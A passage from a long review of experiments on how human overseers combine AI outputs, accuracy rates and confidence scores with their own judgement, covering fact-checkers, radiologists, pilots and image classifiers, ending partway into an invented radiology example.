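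The same correction would harm overseers who use a stated accuracy rate properly. A radiologist who knows she is right 85% of the time should keep her own answer when a program that is 80% accurate disagrees. If the program's stated rate is 90%, she will defer to the program and make more mistakes. After some weeks she may also notice that the program is right less often than stated. She may then start ignoring the stated rate, like the speed-dating participants who saw a model with a stated accuracy of 90% score 55%.

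## Experiments that measure how people weigh the AI against themselves

An overseer who is right 70% of the time but keeps overriding an AI that is right 90% of the time may be underestimating the AI. Or she may accept that figure but believe she is right 95% of the time herself. Telling her the AI's accuracy could correct the first mistake but not the second.

Most experiments so far measured how often people switched to the AI's answer, which doesn't separate these two mistakes. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how strong a person's own evidence was, how strong the person thought it was, and how far the AI's output moved them.

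### Fact-checking with an AI's probability

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each, from a database built on Wikipedia in which 65% of the statements were true. Each statement appeared with a calibrated probability that it was true, based on the output of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. GPT-4o had no internet access in this experiment, but participants could search the web. They entered their own probability and then saw the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities.

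Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have reached by following the AI on every statement. But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others, depending on how confident the AI was.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of people who saw it | Accuracy of following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
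| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 65% | 67% | 65% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People beat the AI when it gave a probability between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better to always accept its answer.

Agarwal and colleagues used this curve to design policies for dividing the work and to predict how accurate each would be. They then tested five policies on about 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each.

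| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the average probability for the statements left to them (57%) | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People always | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People always | One of three levels (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
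| People always | Only the overall share of true statements (65%) | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy automated the confident cases and left the uncertain ones to people who could see the AI's probability. It was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than letting people decide every case with the same information. Almost all of this benefit came from dividing the cases. Hiding the AI's probability from people on the uncertain cases lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Automation also cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20.

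When people decided every case, the AI's information raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points, and showing three probability levels worked as well as showing the full range. Each level appeared as a number, so the result doesn't show that colours or words like "likely true" would work equally well.

Predictions based on the first experiment were all within 1.6 points of the results. They rest on the assumption that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, however the AI arrived at it. This was not quite true for people who saw only the overall share of true statements. They did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people.

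The cutoffs of 33% and 69% are specific to this model, these participants and a task where both kinds of mistake count equally. To use the same method, an overseer would need to measure her own accuracy at each level of AI confidence, with the AI's output on the screen.

### Overconfidence in one's own evidence

The curve is enough to choose a policy, but it doesn't show why people did worse than a confident AI. Agarwal and colleagues point out that either undervaluing the AI or overvaluing one's own evidence could produce the same curve.

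Agarwal and colleagues separated the two by using the people who saw only the overall share of true statements. These people had no AI probability for the individual statement, so their answers reflected their own evidence. If statements they rated at 90% were true only 75% of the time, for example, their evidence supported a probability of 75%. The researchers then estimated how strong people's own evidence was when they also saw the AI's probability, allowing for changes in effort. They compared this estimate with the probabilities people reported to work out how people had combined their own evidence with the AI's probability.

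The participants gave their own evidence far too much weight and the AI's only slightly too little. Weighting both correctly would have raised their accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting only their overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only the underweighting of the AI by 0.1. Their raw answers also show overconfidence. Among people who saw the AI's probability, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

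People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it was sure were true than on those it gave a 50% chance of being true. However, the estimated effect on the quality of their evidence was small, and mostly limited to statements the AI confidently rated as false.

This diagnosis requires stronger assumptions than the comparison of policies does. It assumes that each person's evidence can be treated as a single number, that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and that time and web searches capture effort. Agarwal and colleagues also didn't preregister this part of the analysis. The ranking of the policies is therefore more certain than the explanation for it.

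### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

A study of professionals reached a different conclusion. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI saw only the X-ray. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct diagnosis.

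The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When participants saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own about 18% closer to them, but didn't become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues studied radiologists who had read the same X-rays with and without the AI. In one version of the experiment, the readings were at least two weeks apart. The radiologists seemed to give their own evidence roughly the right weight, but to give the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

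The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. If 10% of patients have a condition and the AI puts one patient's risk at 30%, that alone is a reason for concern. But a radiologist who has already seen a suspicious shadow should consider what risk the AI usually gives for X-rays with a shadow like that. If it usually gives 60%, then 30% is reassuring. In the experiment, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas the best use of both sources would have lowered them.

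The second mistake, ignoring shared information, is needed to explain how the AI could do harm, because it can move a person in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues show that someone who only underweights the AI still benefits from it, since she moves in the right direction but not far enough. They sorted the readings by whether a person who ignores shared information should gain or lose from seeing the AI's output, and measured error as the distance between the reported probability and the correct answer (0 or 1).

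| Predicted effect of seeing the AI | Share of readings | Observed change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Could help or harm | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Harms | 21.5% | +0.043 |

Weighted by their shares of the readings, these changes add up to almost zero, because the AI helped the radiologists on about a quarter of readings and hurt them on the rest.

The radiologists gave the AI little weight, but only 16% of those surveyed thought it was inaccurate. They had seen its published performance and 50 example cases before they started. The low weight therefore doesn't show that they didn't believe it was accurate. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists had mistaken beliefs about the AI or combined the evidence badly.

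Expert opinion is also a less certain basis for the correct diagnosis than a biopsy. The main results held under several other definitions of the correct diagnosis, including one restricted to cases where the experts were clear.

### How both diagnoses can be right

Both studies used versions of a formula that gives each source a weight:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w_{\text{AI}}\log\frac{x}{1-x}+w_{\text{own}}\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

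Here $x$ is the AI's probability, $s$ is the probability supported by the person's own evidence, and $p$ is the person's final probability. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and the sources are independent, both weights should be 1. A person who gives evidence a lower weight treats it as weaker than it is. For instance, a weight of 0.5 turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1.

The fact-checkers gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and themselves 1.6. The radiologists gave the AI 0.26 and themselves 0.87. If the AI's odds are 4 to 1 in favour of a claim and the person's own evidence is 5 to 2 against it, the claim is 62% likely to be true.

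| | Final probability | After correcting only the weight on their own evidence | After correcting only the weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 41% | 55% | 48% |
| Radiologists | 39% | 36% | 64% |

The fact-checkers and the radiologists would both override the AI when they shouldn't. The fact-checkers would reach the right answer if they became less sure of themselves, and the radiologists would if they took the AI more seriously, so advice that helped one group would do little for the other.

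Researchers can't tell from overrides alone which advice a person needs. When wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, she accepts the claim if the right-hand side of the formula is above zero, so doubling both weights changes none of her decisions. Her overrides depend only on the ratio between the weights, which is 0.5 for the fact-checkers and 0.3 for the radiologists. To separate overconfidence from neglect of the AI, researchers have to ask for probabilities, as both studies did.

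In the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. The tasks may also explain some of the difference. The fact-checkers could search the web and the AI could not, so their information overlapped little, whereas the radiologists and their AI looked at the same image. The fact-checkers also saw the correct answer and the AI's probability together after every statement, which may have taught them how far to trust the AI.

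Part of the difference could also come from how the studies measured people's own evidence. The fact-checking study compared it with how often people were right. The radiology study compared each radiologist's reports with and without the AI, so a radiologist who was equally overconfident both times would still get a weight near 1. But Agarwal and colleagues found similar results after correcting the reports for miscalibration, which suggests this probably isn't the main explanation.

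Both papers recommend a similar division of work. In the radiology study too, the best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it.

### Showing radiologists their own record

If overseers overrate themselves, the obvious remedy is to show them how they compare with the AI. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this with eight practising radiologists who read prostate MRI scans. Biopsies had shown which patients had clinically significant cancer.

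In the first study, each radiologist diagnosed 75 patients, saw the AI's answer for each one and could then change their own. At least 30 days later, they saw a page with their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with its help. The page also showed how often they had changed their minds and whether the changes had been right. They had to answer a question about these figures before reading 100 more scans, this time with the AI's answer visible from the start.

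In the first study, the AI was right on 69.3% of patients and the radiologists on 63.2%. They disagreed on about 23 of the 75 patients, and these accuracies imply that the AI was right in about 60% of the disagreements. The radiologists switched to the AI's answer in only 20% of them. The gain in accuracy implies that roughly three-quarters of these switches were correct, but they were so rare that the radiologists' final accuracy was only 66.2%.

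The feedback changed little. On the 50 patients who appeared in both studies, the radiologists' accuracy with the AI was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it, compared with 70.0% for the AI alone. Across all scans, their final answers matched the AI's 75.5% of the time in the first study and 78.4% in the second. When they overrode the AI in the second study, they were right only 35% of the time.

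In both studies, the AI alone caught a larger share of the cancers than the radiologists did with its help, and also cleared a larger share of the patients without significant cancer, though not all of these differences were statistically significant. If the averages are right, the AI alone would have been better however one weighs missed cancers against false alarms. So the harm of missing a cancer, which could justify overriding an AI even when it is usually right, doesn't explain these results.

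A more sympathetic explanation is that the feedback was weak evidence. An average radiologist would have seen that the AI was about 6 percentage points more accurate over 75 patients. With 23 disagreements, the standard error of that gap is also about 6 points, so a radiologist could reasonably have attributed it to chance. It takes many disagreements to establish which of the two is more accurate, and 75 cases may not include enough.

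The design also can't isolate the effect of the feedback. When the radiologists saw their record, they also began seeing the AI's answer first, so either change could have affected how often they agreed with it. No comparison group read the second set of scans without feedback. With only eight participants, Chen and colleagues could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Combining the judgments of several radiologists was more promising but did not consistently beat the AI alone. A majority vote among the eight, each using the AI, was right on 73.3% of patients in the first study, compared with 69.3% for the AI alone. In the second study, the vote was right on 75.0%, compared with 76.0% for the AI.

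### Learning about an AI of unknown reliability

Overseers who aren't given an accuracy figure may have to judge the AI from the outcomes they see. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians can do this. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision to give or withhold the drug, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

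In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labeled "highly sensitive." The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the physicians' average rating was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

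In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47, respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

The first result is weaker evidence of biased learning than it looks. A typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, so the difference between the two observed recovery rates has a standard error of about 14 points. A physician who started with good reason to trust the labels couldn't have ruled out a 20-point difference. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate biased learning from sensible deference to a system that physicians may have assumed someone had validated.

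The second result is harder to defend. A typical physician saw about 34 treated and 26 untreated patients, which is enough to rule out an effect of 50 points. Some physicians may have reported how many treated patients recovered rather than how much the drug helped. Their ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients were close to the 70% recovery rate in both experiments, even though the drug worked in only one of them. But this can't explain the lower ratings for the other patients.

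The physicians' trust in the labels also limited what they could learn. They treated almost all the "highly sensitive" patients in the first experiment, so they saw only about three go without the drug.

These physicians relied on the AI too much, unlike the fact-checkers and radiologists. But they had no access to patients' symptoms, scans or history, so they had no evidence of their own to overrate. The experiment therefore tests whether people notice that an AI is wrong, but not how they weigh it against their own judgement.

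The photograph experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* does test this, because its 377 participants saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise their estimates of how likely a person was to be over 21. Their first estimates were on the correct side of 50% in 62% of cases, and their final estimates were in 66%. The AI was right 76% of the time and was more accurate than 98% of the participants had been on their own.

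Half the participants had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time. When asked afterwards, they estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, while those who had received no figure estimated 67%. Both groups underestimated the AI somewhat, and stating the rate barely changed their estimates.

But underestimating the AI can't explain how participants revised their estimates. When the AI's answer was "over 21", participants whose first estimate was at most 10% moved from an average of 2.5% to 32%, while those who started between 40% and 50% moved by only about 8 points. The AI labeled 82.5% of people over 21 as "over 21", along with 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. If the AI's evidence were independent of the participants' own, the first group should have moved only to about 7%, and someone starting at 45% should have moved to 69%. Participants reacted too much when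 the AI contradicted a firm opinion and too little when they were unsure and needed it most.

The large changes in participants' estimates may have been sensible, though. Participants gave first estimates of 96% or more on 14% of the photographs, although they were not very good at the task. Someone who says 2.5% and then learns that the AI disagrees may realise that her first answer was too extreme. Recording beliefs before and after a recommendation shows how far people move, but how far they should move depends on how reliable their first belief was and how much their evidence overlaps with the AI's.

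### Judging an AI by how often it agrees

People who never learn the right answers can still see whether the AI agrees with them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people with no information about a model's performance relied on it more if it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. The effect of agreement changed once they learned how well the model did overall.

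This is not an unreasonable way to judge an AI. For a question with two possible answers, an AI with accuracy $a$ and an overseer with accuracy $c$ whose errors are independent will agree with probability

$$A=ac+(1-a)(1-c)$$

so an overseer who knows her own accuracy can work out the AI's:

$$a=\frac{A+c-1}{2c-1}$$

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the overseer is right 75% of the time. They will agree on 70% of cases. If she knows that her own accuracy is 75%, the formula correctly gives 90% for the AI's. If she thinks her own accuracy is 95%, the formula gives 72% for the AI's, and she will conclude that she should override the AI whenever they disagree.

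Overconfidence can therefore lead overseers to distrust the AI. If a researcher asked this overseer how accurate the AI is, she would say 72%, and she would seem to have misjudged the AI rather than herself. Telling her that the AI is 90% accurate might not help, since her own experience seems to contradict that figure.

An overseer can estimate the AI's accuracy more safely by counting only the cases where she feels confident, because if she is nearly always right on them, how often the AI agrees with her is close to how often it is right. But those are probably the easy cases, and confident people are often wrong. The fact-checkers were wrong on 16% to 29% of the statements they felt certain about.

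Agreement is an even less reliable guide to the AI's accuracy when the AI and the person make the same errors. In the first prostate study, the AI and the radiologists agreed on about 70% of patients, although independent errors would have produced only 55%. A radiologist who entered that agreement rate and her true accuracy of 63% into the formula would have estimated the AI's accuracy at 125%. She could tell something was wrong because that figure is impossible, but with fewer shared errors the formula would give a plausible figure that was still too high.

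### When reliance comes close to the best possible

Not every experiment finds that people rely on AI badly. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 132 people sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dogs, bicycles and ovens. Each person worked with one of three AI classifiers: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. The classifier's suggestions appeared beside 192 of the photographs, in darker shades when it was more confident. Participants saw the right answer after every photograph.

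People did better with the AI than without it at all three levels, even when the AI was less accurate than they were. Their accuracy came close to a benchmark that counted a photograph as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right alone. This benchmark is demanding because a person could reach it only by always choosing the right answer when just one of the two had it. If both are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the benchmark is 91%.

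It isn't a strict upper limit, however, because the classifier often highlighted several categories. Someone who can't name a distorted object may recognise it once it appears on a short list, even if the AI's first choice is wrong. The photographs may have been unusually well suited to cooperation because a suggested answer is easy to check against the picture, unlike a probability that a tumour is present.

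Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three explanations for the good results. People know how well they can recognise everyday objects, they had to state their confidence in each answer, and they received feedback on every photograph. The first seems the most convincing, because the fact-checkers also reported probabilities and received feedback on every statement, but still overrated their own evidence. The physicians also received feedback on every patient and still trusted meaningless labels.

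The AI's suggestions appeared together with the photograph, so there is no record of what each person would have answered without them. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, developed a way to estimate how often people switch to the AI's answer in such experiments. If people would be right on a photograph with probability $\theta$ alone, and switch to a conflicting suggestion with probability $\tau$, then they should be right with probability

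$$\theta+(1-\theta)\tau$$

when the AI's suggestion is correct. For example, if people are right 60% of the time without help and 84% of the time with a correct suggestion, they must have switched in 60% of the cases where they would otherwise have been wrong.

Tejeda and colleagues checked the method against a second experiment, in which people answered before seeing the suggestion, and found similar patterns of switching. They also concluded that people used the AI's advice quite effectively. But the formula assumes that people think just as hard about a photograph when a suggestion is already on the screen, and the fact-checkers put in less effort when they could see that the AI was confident. Asking people to answer first avoids this problem, but they may become attached to their answer. The radiologists reading prostate scans kept their first answer in four out of five disagreements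 with the AI.

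## Experiments comparing overall, per-domain and per-item reliability information

### Pilots in simulated icing

A pilot who knows only that a decision aid is right 70% of the time has the same reason to follow it on every approach. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots do better with information that changes from case to case. Their aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half received only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

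The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Price (2012) adds in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* that the fixed figure was 70%, and that the updated display covered the current trial and the four before it. Price also reports that pilots with the fixed figure made twice as many errors on the main task. They were also more likely to follow the aid when they shouldn't have, especially when they were busy.

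In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions with one of two decision aids or with none. Accurate information from either aid improved their handling of the ice, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those who had no aid.

This is the most direct evidence that item-level confidence can be more useful than an overall rate, and it comes from professionals. But there were only 15 pilots in each group, and a pilot finds out within seconds whether a response is working and can try another, which the radiologist can't do. The display may also have taken up the pilots' attention. They had to watch a panel for equipment failures, but both groups missed every one, so, as Price points out, it is impossible to tell.

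In Price's own experiment, participants chose among prescription drug plans with the help of an aid that recommended one, and they saw feedback after every choice. None of the confidence displays improved their trust or performance compared with having no display. Price suspects that participants may have judged the aid by its track record instead.

A second direct comparison also favours the overall figure. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* summarises a 2022 study in which Rechkemmer and Yin varied a model's stated accuracy, its observed accuracy and the confidence shown with each prediction. Confidence had little effect on trust, and both kinds of accuracy had more. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes the same study as finding that confidence percentages had limited effects on reliance when people also saw the stated accuracy. The conflict with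 the icing result may come partly from the measure, since a score that raises trust in some outputs and lowers it in others can leave average trust unchanged. People who see an overall rate beside a changing score may also pay more attention to the overall rate.

### Confidence scores for individual outputs

Researchers can test whether people use a model's confidence by checking whether their reliance on the model varies with it from case to case. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted whether someone in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. After practising on 20 cases, they judged 40, giving their own answer before choosing between it and the model's. They earned five cents for each correct final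 answer and lost two for each wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues showed half their participants the model's confidence, which was well calibrated. They drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%. When the model's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw it followed the model much more often than those who didn't, but at lower levels there was little difference. Participants who didn't see the model's confidence followed it about equally often at every level. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to hand over a case to the model without seeing its answer.

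The final decisions were no more accurate with the confidence score than without it, and the override rule explains why. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate in every confidence band, so the best simple policy was to always accept its answer. The score could have improved on that policy only if participants had also known which of their own answers were unusually likely to be right.

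Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. They had tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the model, but this lowered its accuracy on ordinary test cases only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it gave them little advantage. The experiment is good evidence that people can respond sensibly to the model's confidence, but there was too little to gain for it to be a good test of whether doing so improves decisions.

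Showing a model's confidence can also make decisions worse. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers used distorted photographs like those in the previous section. The 135 participants classified each photograph first alone and then with a suggestion from one of three classifiers. Some saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw its confidence in every category, shown as lighter or darker shades.

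Seeing the classifier's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate classifier, lowered them by 23% with the least accurate, and made no significant difference with the middle one. Someone who would otherwise be right on 70% of the photographs would be right on about 73% with the most accurate classifier and about 64% with the least accurate. People switched their answers more often when they saw the worst classifier's confidence, and less often when they saw the best one's.

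Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that calibration was responsible, because the least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated and its dark shades may have misled people. But accuracy and calibration varied together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The confidence display also showed several answers where the other display showed one, and that difference may itself have affected the results.

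Offering more than one answer can help when a model is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which a model had low confidence, only 46 of which it got right. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model got right and by 5.3 points on the items it got wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. Weighted by the number of items, the average gain was about 10 points, with no sign that the wrong suggestions did harm overall.

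### Calibrating the scores

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) used two tasks to test whether correcting miscalibrated confidence makes it less misleading. In one, 150 people each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, then saw a model's probability of repayment and could change their rating.

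Calibration reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from about 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain, and from about 6 to less than 1 for loans. But people's ratings followed the calibrated probabilities about as closely as the uncalibrated ones, and people reported about the same trust in both.

This isn't very surprising, because the original errors were modest and nobody could detect a gap of 6 or 9 points from 20 cases. The main measure was also the correlation between the probabilities and people's ratings, which hardly depends on whether predictions stated at 80% come true 80% of the time. Someone who cancels a picnic whenever the stated chance of rain exceeds 70% would make better choices with calibrated forecasts, but the correlation might not rise.

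In both tasks, people's ratings did correlate significantly more strongly with the displayed probabilities when the researchers adjusted the calibrated values for the distortions that prospect theory predicts. Their formula changes a calibrated 80% to about 94% and a calibrated 30% to about 26%. But spreading numbers further apart can raise a correlation even if people respond to each number as before, and the study didn't compare how well the decisions turned out.

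The case for giving overseers calibrated scores therefore rests on the decision rule, which compares the AI's chance of being right with the overseer's own. If the AI's score is 15 points too high, an overseer following the rule will wrongly accept the AI's answer when their own chance of being right is higher by less than 15 points. The experiment gives no reason to expect people to notice better calibration or to change their behaviour because of it.

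### Confidence that language models state

Language models can state their confidence in an answer in words or numbers. The blog post *The Confidence Score Your Users Learned to Ignore* (tianpan.co, 2026) collects results for older models. The probabilities stated by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and a similar model differed from the models' actual accuracy by more than 37 percentage points on average. In one study, GPT-4 gave 87% of its answers the highest possible confidence. A randomly chosen right answer from GPT-4 would have a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

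Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures don't describe current ones. But the gap can still be large on problems near the limit of a model's ability. On the open geometry problems that Khaitan and colleagues studied, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's average stated probability of success was about six times its actual success rate.

Recalibration can fix only part of this problem. If a model's answers at "95%" are right 60% of the time, an overseer can treat 95% as 60%, but the same correction applies to every answer with that score. When most answers share the top score, as GPT-4's did, recalibration gives them all the same probability, which is little better than an overall rate. To separate the right answers from the wrong ones, the overseer needs a different signal, such as a check of the work or whether the model gives the same answer when asked again.

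People can use a language model's probabilities when someone has calibrated them first. The fact-checkers in the previous section, whose accuracy varied with GPT-4o's confidence, saw probabilities that Agarwal and colleagues had calibrated. That result doesn't apply to a chatbot that adds "I'm 90% sure" to an answer. Before relying on such a statement, an overseer should find out how often the model's "90%" answers have been right on the kind of case she handles.

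### Telling people where a model fails

If a model doesn't detect a weakness, its confidence won't fall on the items affected. Per-domain accuracy can still reveal the weakness because it is calculated from the model's past results. In the tissue-image study, for example, the AI failed on only one kind of image, so its accuracy on each kind would have pointed overseers to the group containing every error.

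*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular kinds of cases. Its 225 participants detected fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds with an AI's help. The descriptions raised overall accuracy on reviews and birds, but not significantly on satellite images.

The improvement came partly because people overrode the AI's systematic failures and partly because they relied on it more for cases that no description covered. The second effect surprised the researchers, but learning where a model is weak is also a reason to trust it more elsewhere. If software is right on 90% of all scans but on less than 90% of children's scans, it must be right on more than 90% of adults' scans.

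The first effect was inconsistent. On reviews, the descriptions did not significantly change accuracy on the cases they covered. The researchers think participants may not have known whether to override the AI even when they knew it was likely to be wrong. With two possible answers, the rule is simple if the description includes an accuracy rate. If the AI is right less than half the time on some kind of review, people should choose the opposite answer. If it is right 60% of the time, someone who can only guess should still accept its answer, even though that rate is much lower than usual. Without a rate, people can't tell from the description which situation they are in.

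Training people on an AI's weaknesses can backfire. In *To Err Is AI!*, He and colleagues compared 177 people who critically examined an AI in a debugging exercise with 57 who didn't. The exercise was meant to teach people when to rely on the AI, but they relied on it less afterwards. The researchers suggest that seeing its weaknesses early may have been the reason. Relying on it less was unhelpful because participants across all groups were right 64% of the time, while the AI was right 80% of the time. Participants also believed that they could outperform it.

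The descriptions and the debugging exercise both drew attention to the AI's errors, but only the descriptions led people to rely on it more elsewhere. The reason is uncertain because the tasks and methods differed in many ways. One plausible reason is that a description shows where a weakness ends, while people may assume that a handful of observed errors is typical of the AI everywhere. Training should therefore show the AI's successes outside the weak region and its accuracy both inside and outside it.

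The cases people see may affect their trust more than what they read. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) exposed a model's limitations to laypeople and found that their trust ratings corresponded most closely to the accuracy and sensitivity they had experienced. The researchers doubt whether this match was more than chance, so it is only weak evidence. But people who train on many of a model's failures could easily underestimate its accuracy, even if a label on the screen gives the correct rate.

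Few experiments directly compare domain-level rates with item-level confidence, and none of the experiments in this section randomly assigned people to see one or the other for the same cases. Zhang and colleagues also blurred the two by telling participants how many times out of 10 the model was correct "on individuals similar to this one", although the number was the model's confidence in a single prediction. Participants may have understood it as a record of performance on a group. If so, the wording could explain part of the score's success.

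### Advice split by data type

Another way to give more detail is to show how an AI reached its output. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 assessed each car once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both together. All participants saw the answer based on both, and half also saw the other two answers. Half of each group saw written explanations.

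Each participant judged 16 cars. Three automotive experts had decided the correct answers. The combined answer was right on 75% of the cars, both when the separate answers agreed and when they conflicted.

People overrode 30.5% of the AI's outputs: 20.8% were correct outputs and 9.7% were wrong ones. About two in three overrides were harmful, and the final decisions were right 63.9% of the time, 11 percentage points below the AI alone. Choosing the same number of overrides at random would have given about 60% accuracy. People did slightly better than that because they overrode 39% of the AI's wrong answers and 28% of its right ones.

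Seeing the separate answers made a noticeable difference only when those answers agreed. On those cars, people who saw the agreement accepted correct advice 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% for people who saw only the combined answer. But they also overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% compared with 37.5%). When the separate answers conflicted, seeing the conflict made almost no difference to either rate. Overall, accuracy was 2.2 points higher with the separate answers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

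Explanations also made people accept more correct advice and raised accuracy by about 3 points. Final accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest one. But the share of the AI's errors that people caught fell from 44% to 35%, so the gain came from accepting more of the advice. The same display could make an overseer who is better than the AI less accurate.

Mishra and colleagues' conclusion that people treated agreement as proof is a little harsh. When two independent assessments that are each right 75% of the time agree, they are right 90% of the time, so agreement is normally a good reason for confidence. Participants got no feedback that could have shown them that agreement meant nothing here. However, both assessments came from the same model, so their errors were probably not independent, and few people would know how much less to trust their agreement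 because of that.

The display lacked a measured link between agreement and accuracy. Suppose a hospital finds that its software is right on 95% of scans when its image-based and history-based assessments agree, and on 65% when they conflict. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time in both cases should accept the software's output when the assessments agree and decide for herself when they conflict. If both of the software's rates are 75%, as in the car experiment, she should ignore whether the assessments agree. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate answers only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict means for reliability. They haven't yet tested whether this leads to more corrective overrides.

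### Choosing a level of detail

Reliability information is useful to an overseer if it separates right outputs from wrong ones, is calibrated, can be estimated from the available data, and is used. None of the three levels of detail (overall, per-domain and per-item) does best on all four criteria.

| | Separates right from wrong outputs | Calibrated | Can be estimated | People use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
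| Overall rate | No | If local cases resemble the test cases | Easily | Often, and sometimes in preference to item-level confidence |
| Domain-level rate | Between groups, but not within them | If each group resembles its test cases | If each group has enough cases | In some tasks, especially when it is clear what to do |
| Item-level confidence | Potentially best | Often only after correction | The model supplies it, but checking it takes many resolved cases | Often, though less clearly beside an overall rate |
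| Separate answers by data type | If agreement predicts accuracy | They carry no probability | Needs a record of accuracy with and without agreement | Yes for agreement, even when it is uninformative |

In an invented example, the radiologist's software is right on 98% of 800 adults' scans and 58% of 200 children's scans. Its confidence is calibrated and takes four values: 99.5% on 760 of the adults' scans, 70% on the other 40, 90% on 40 of the children's scans, and 50% on the other 160. Both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

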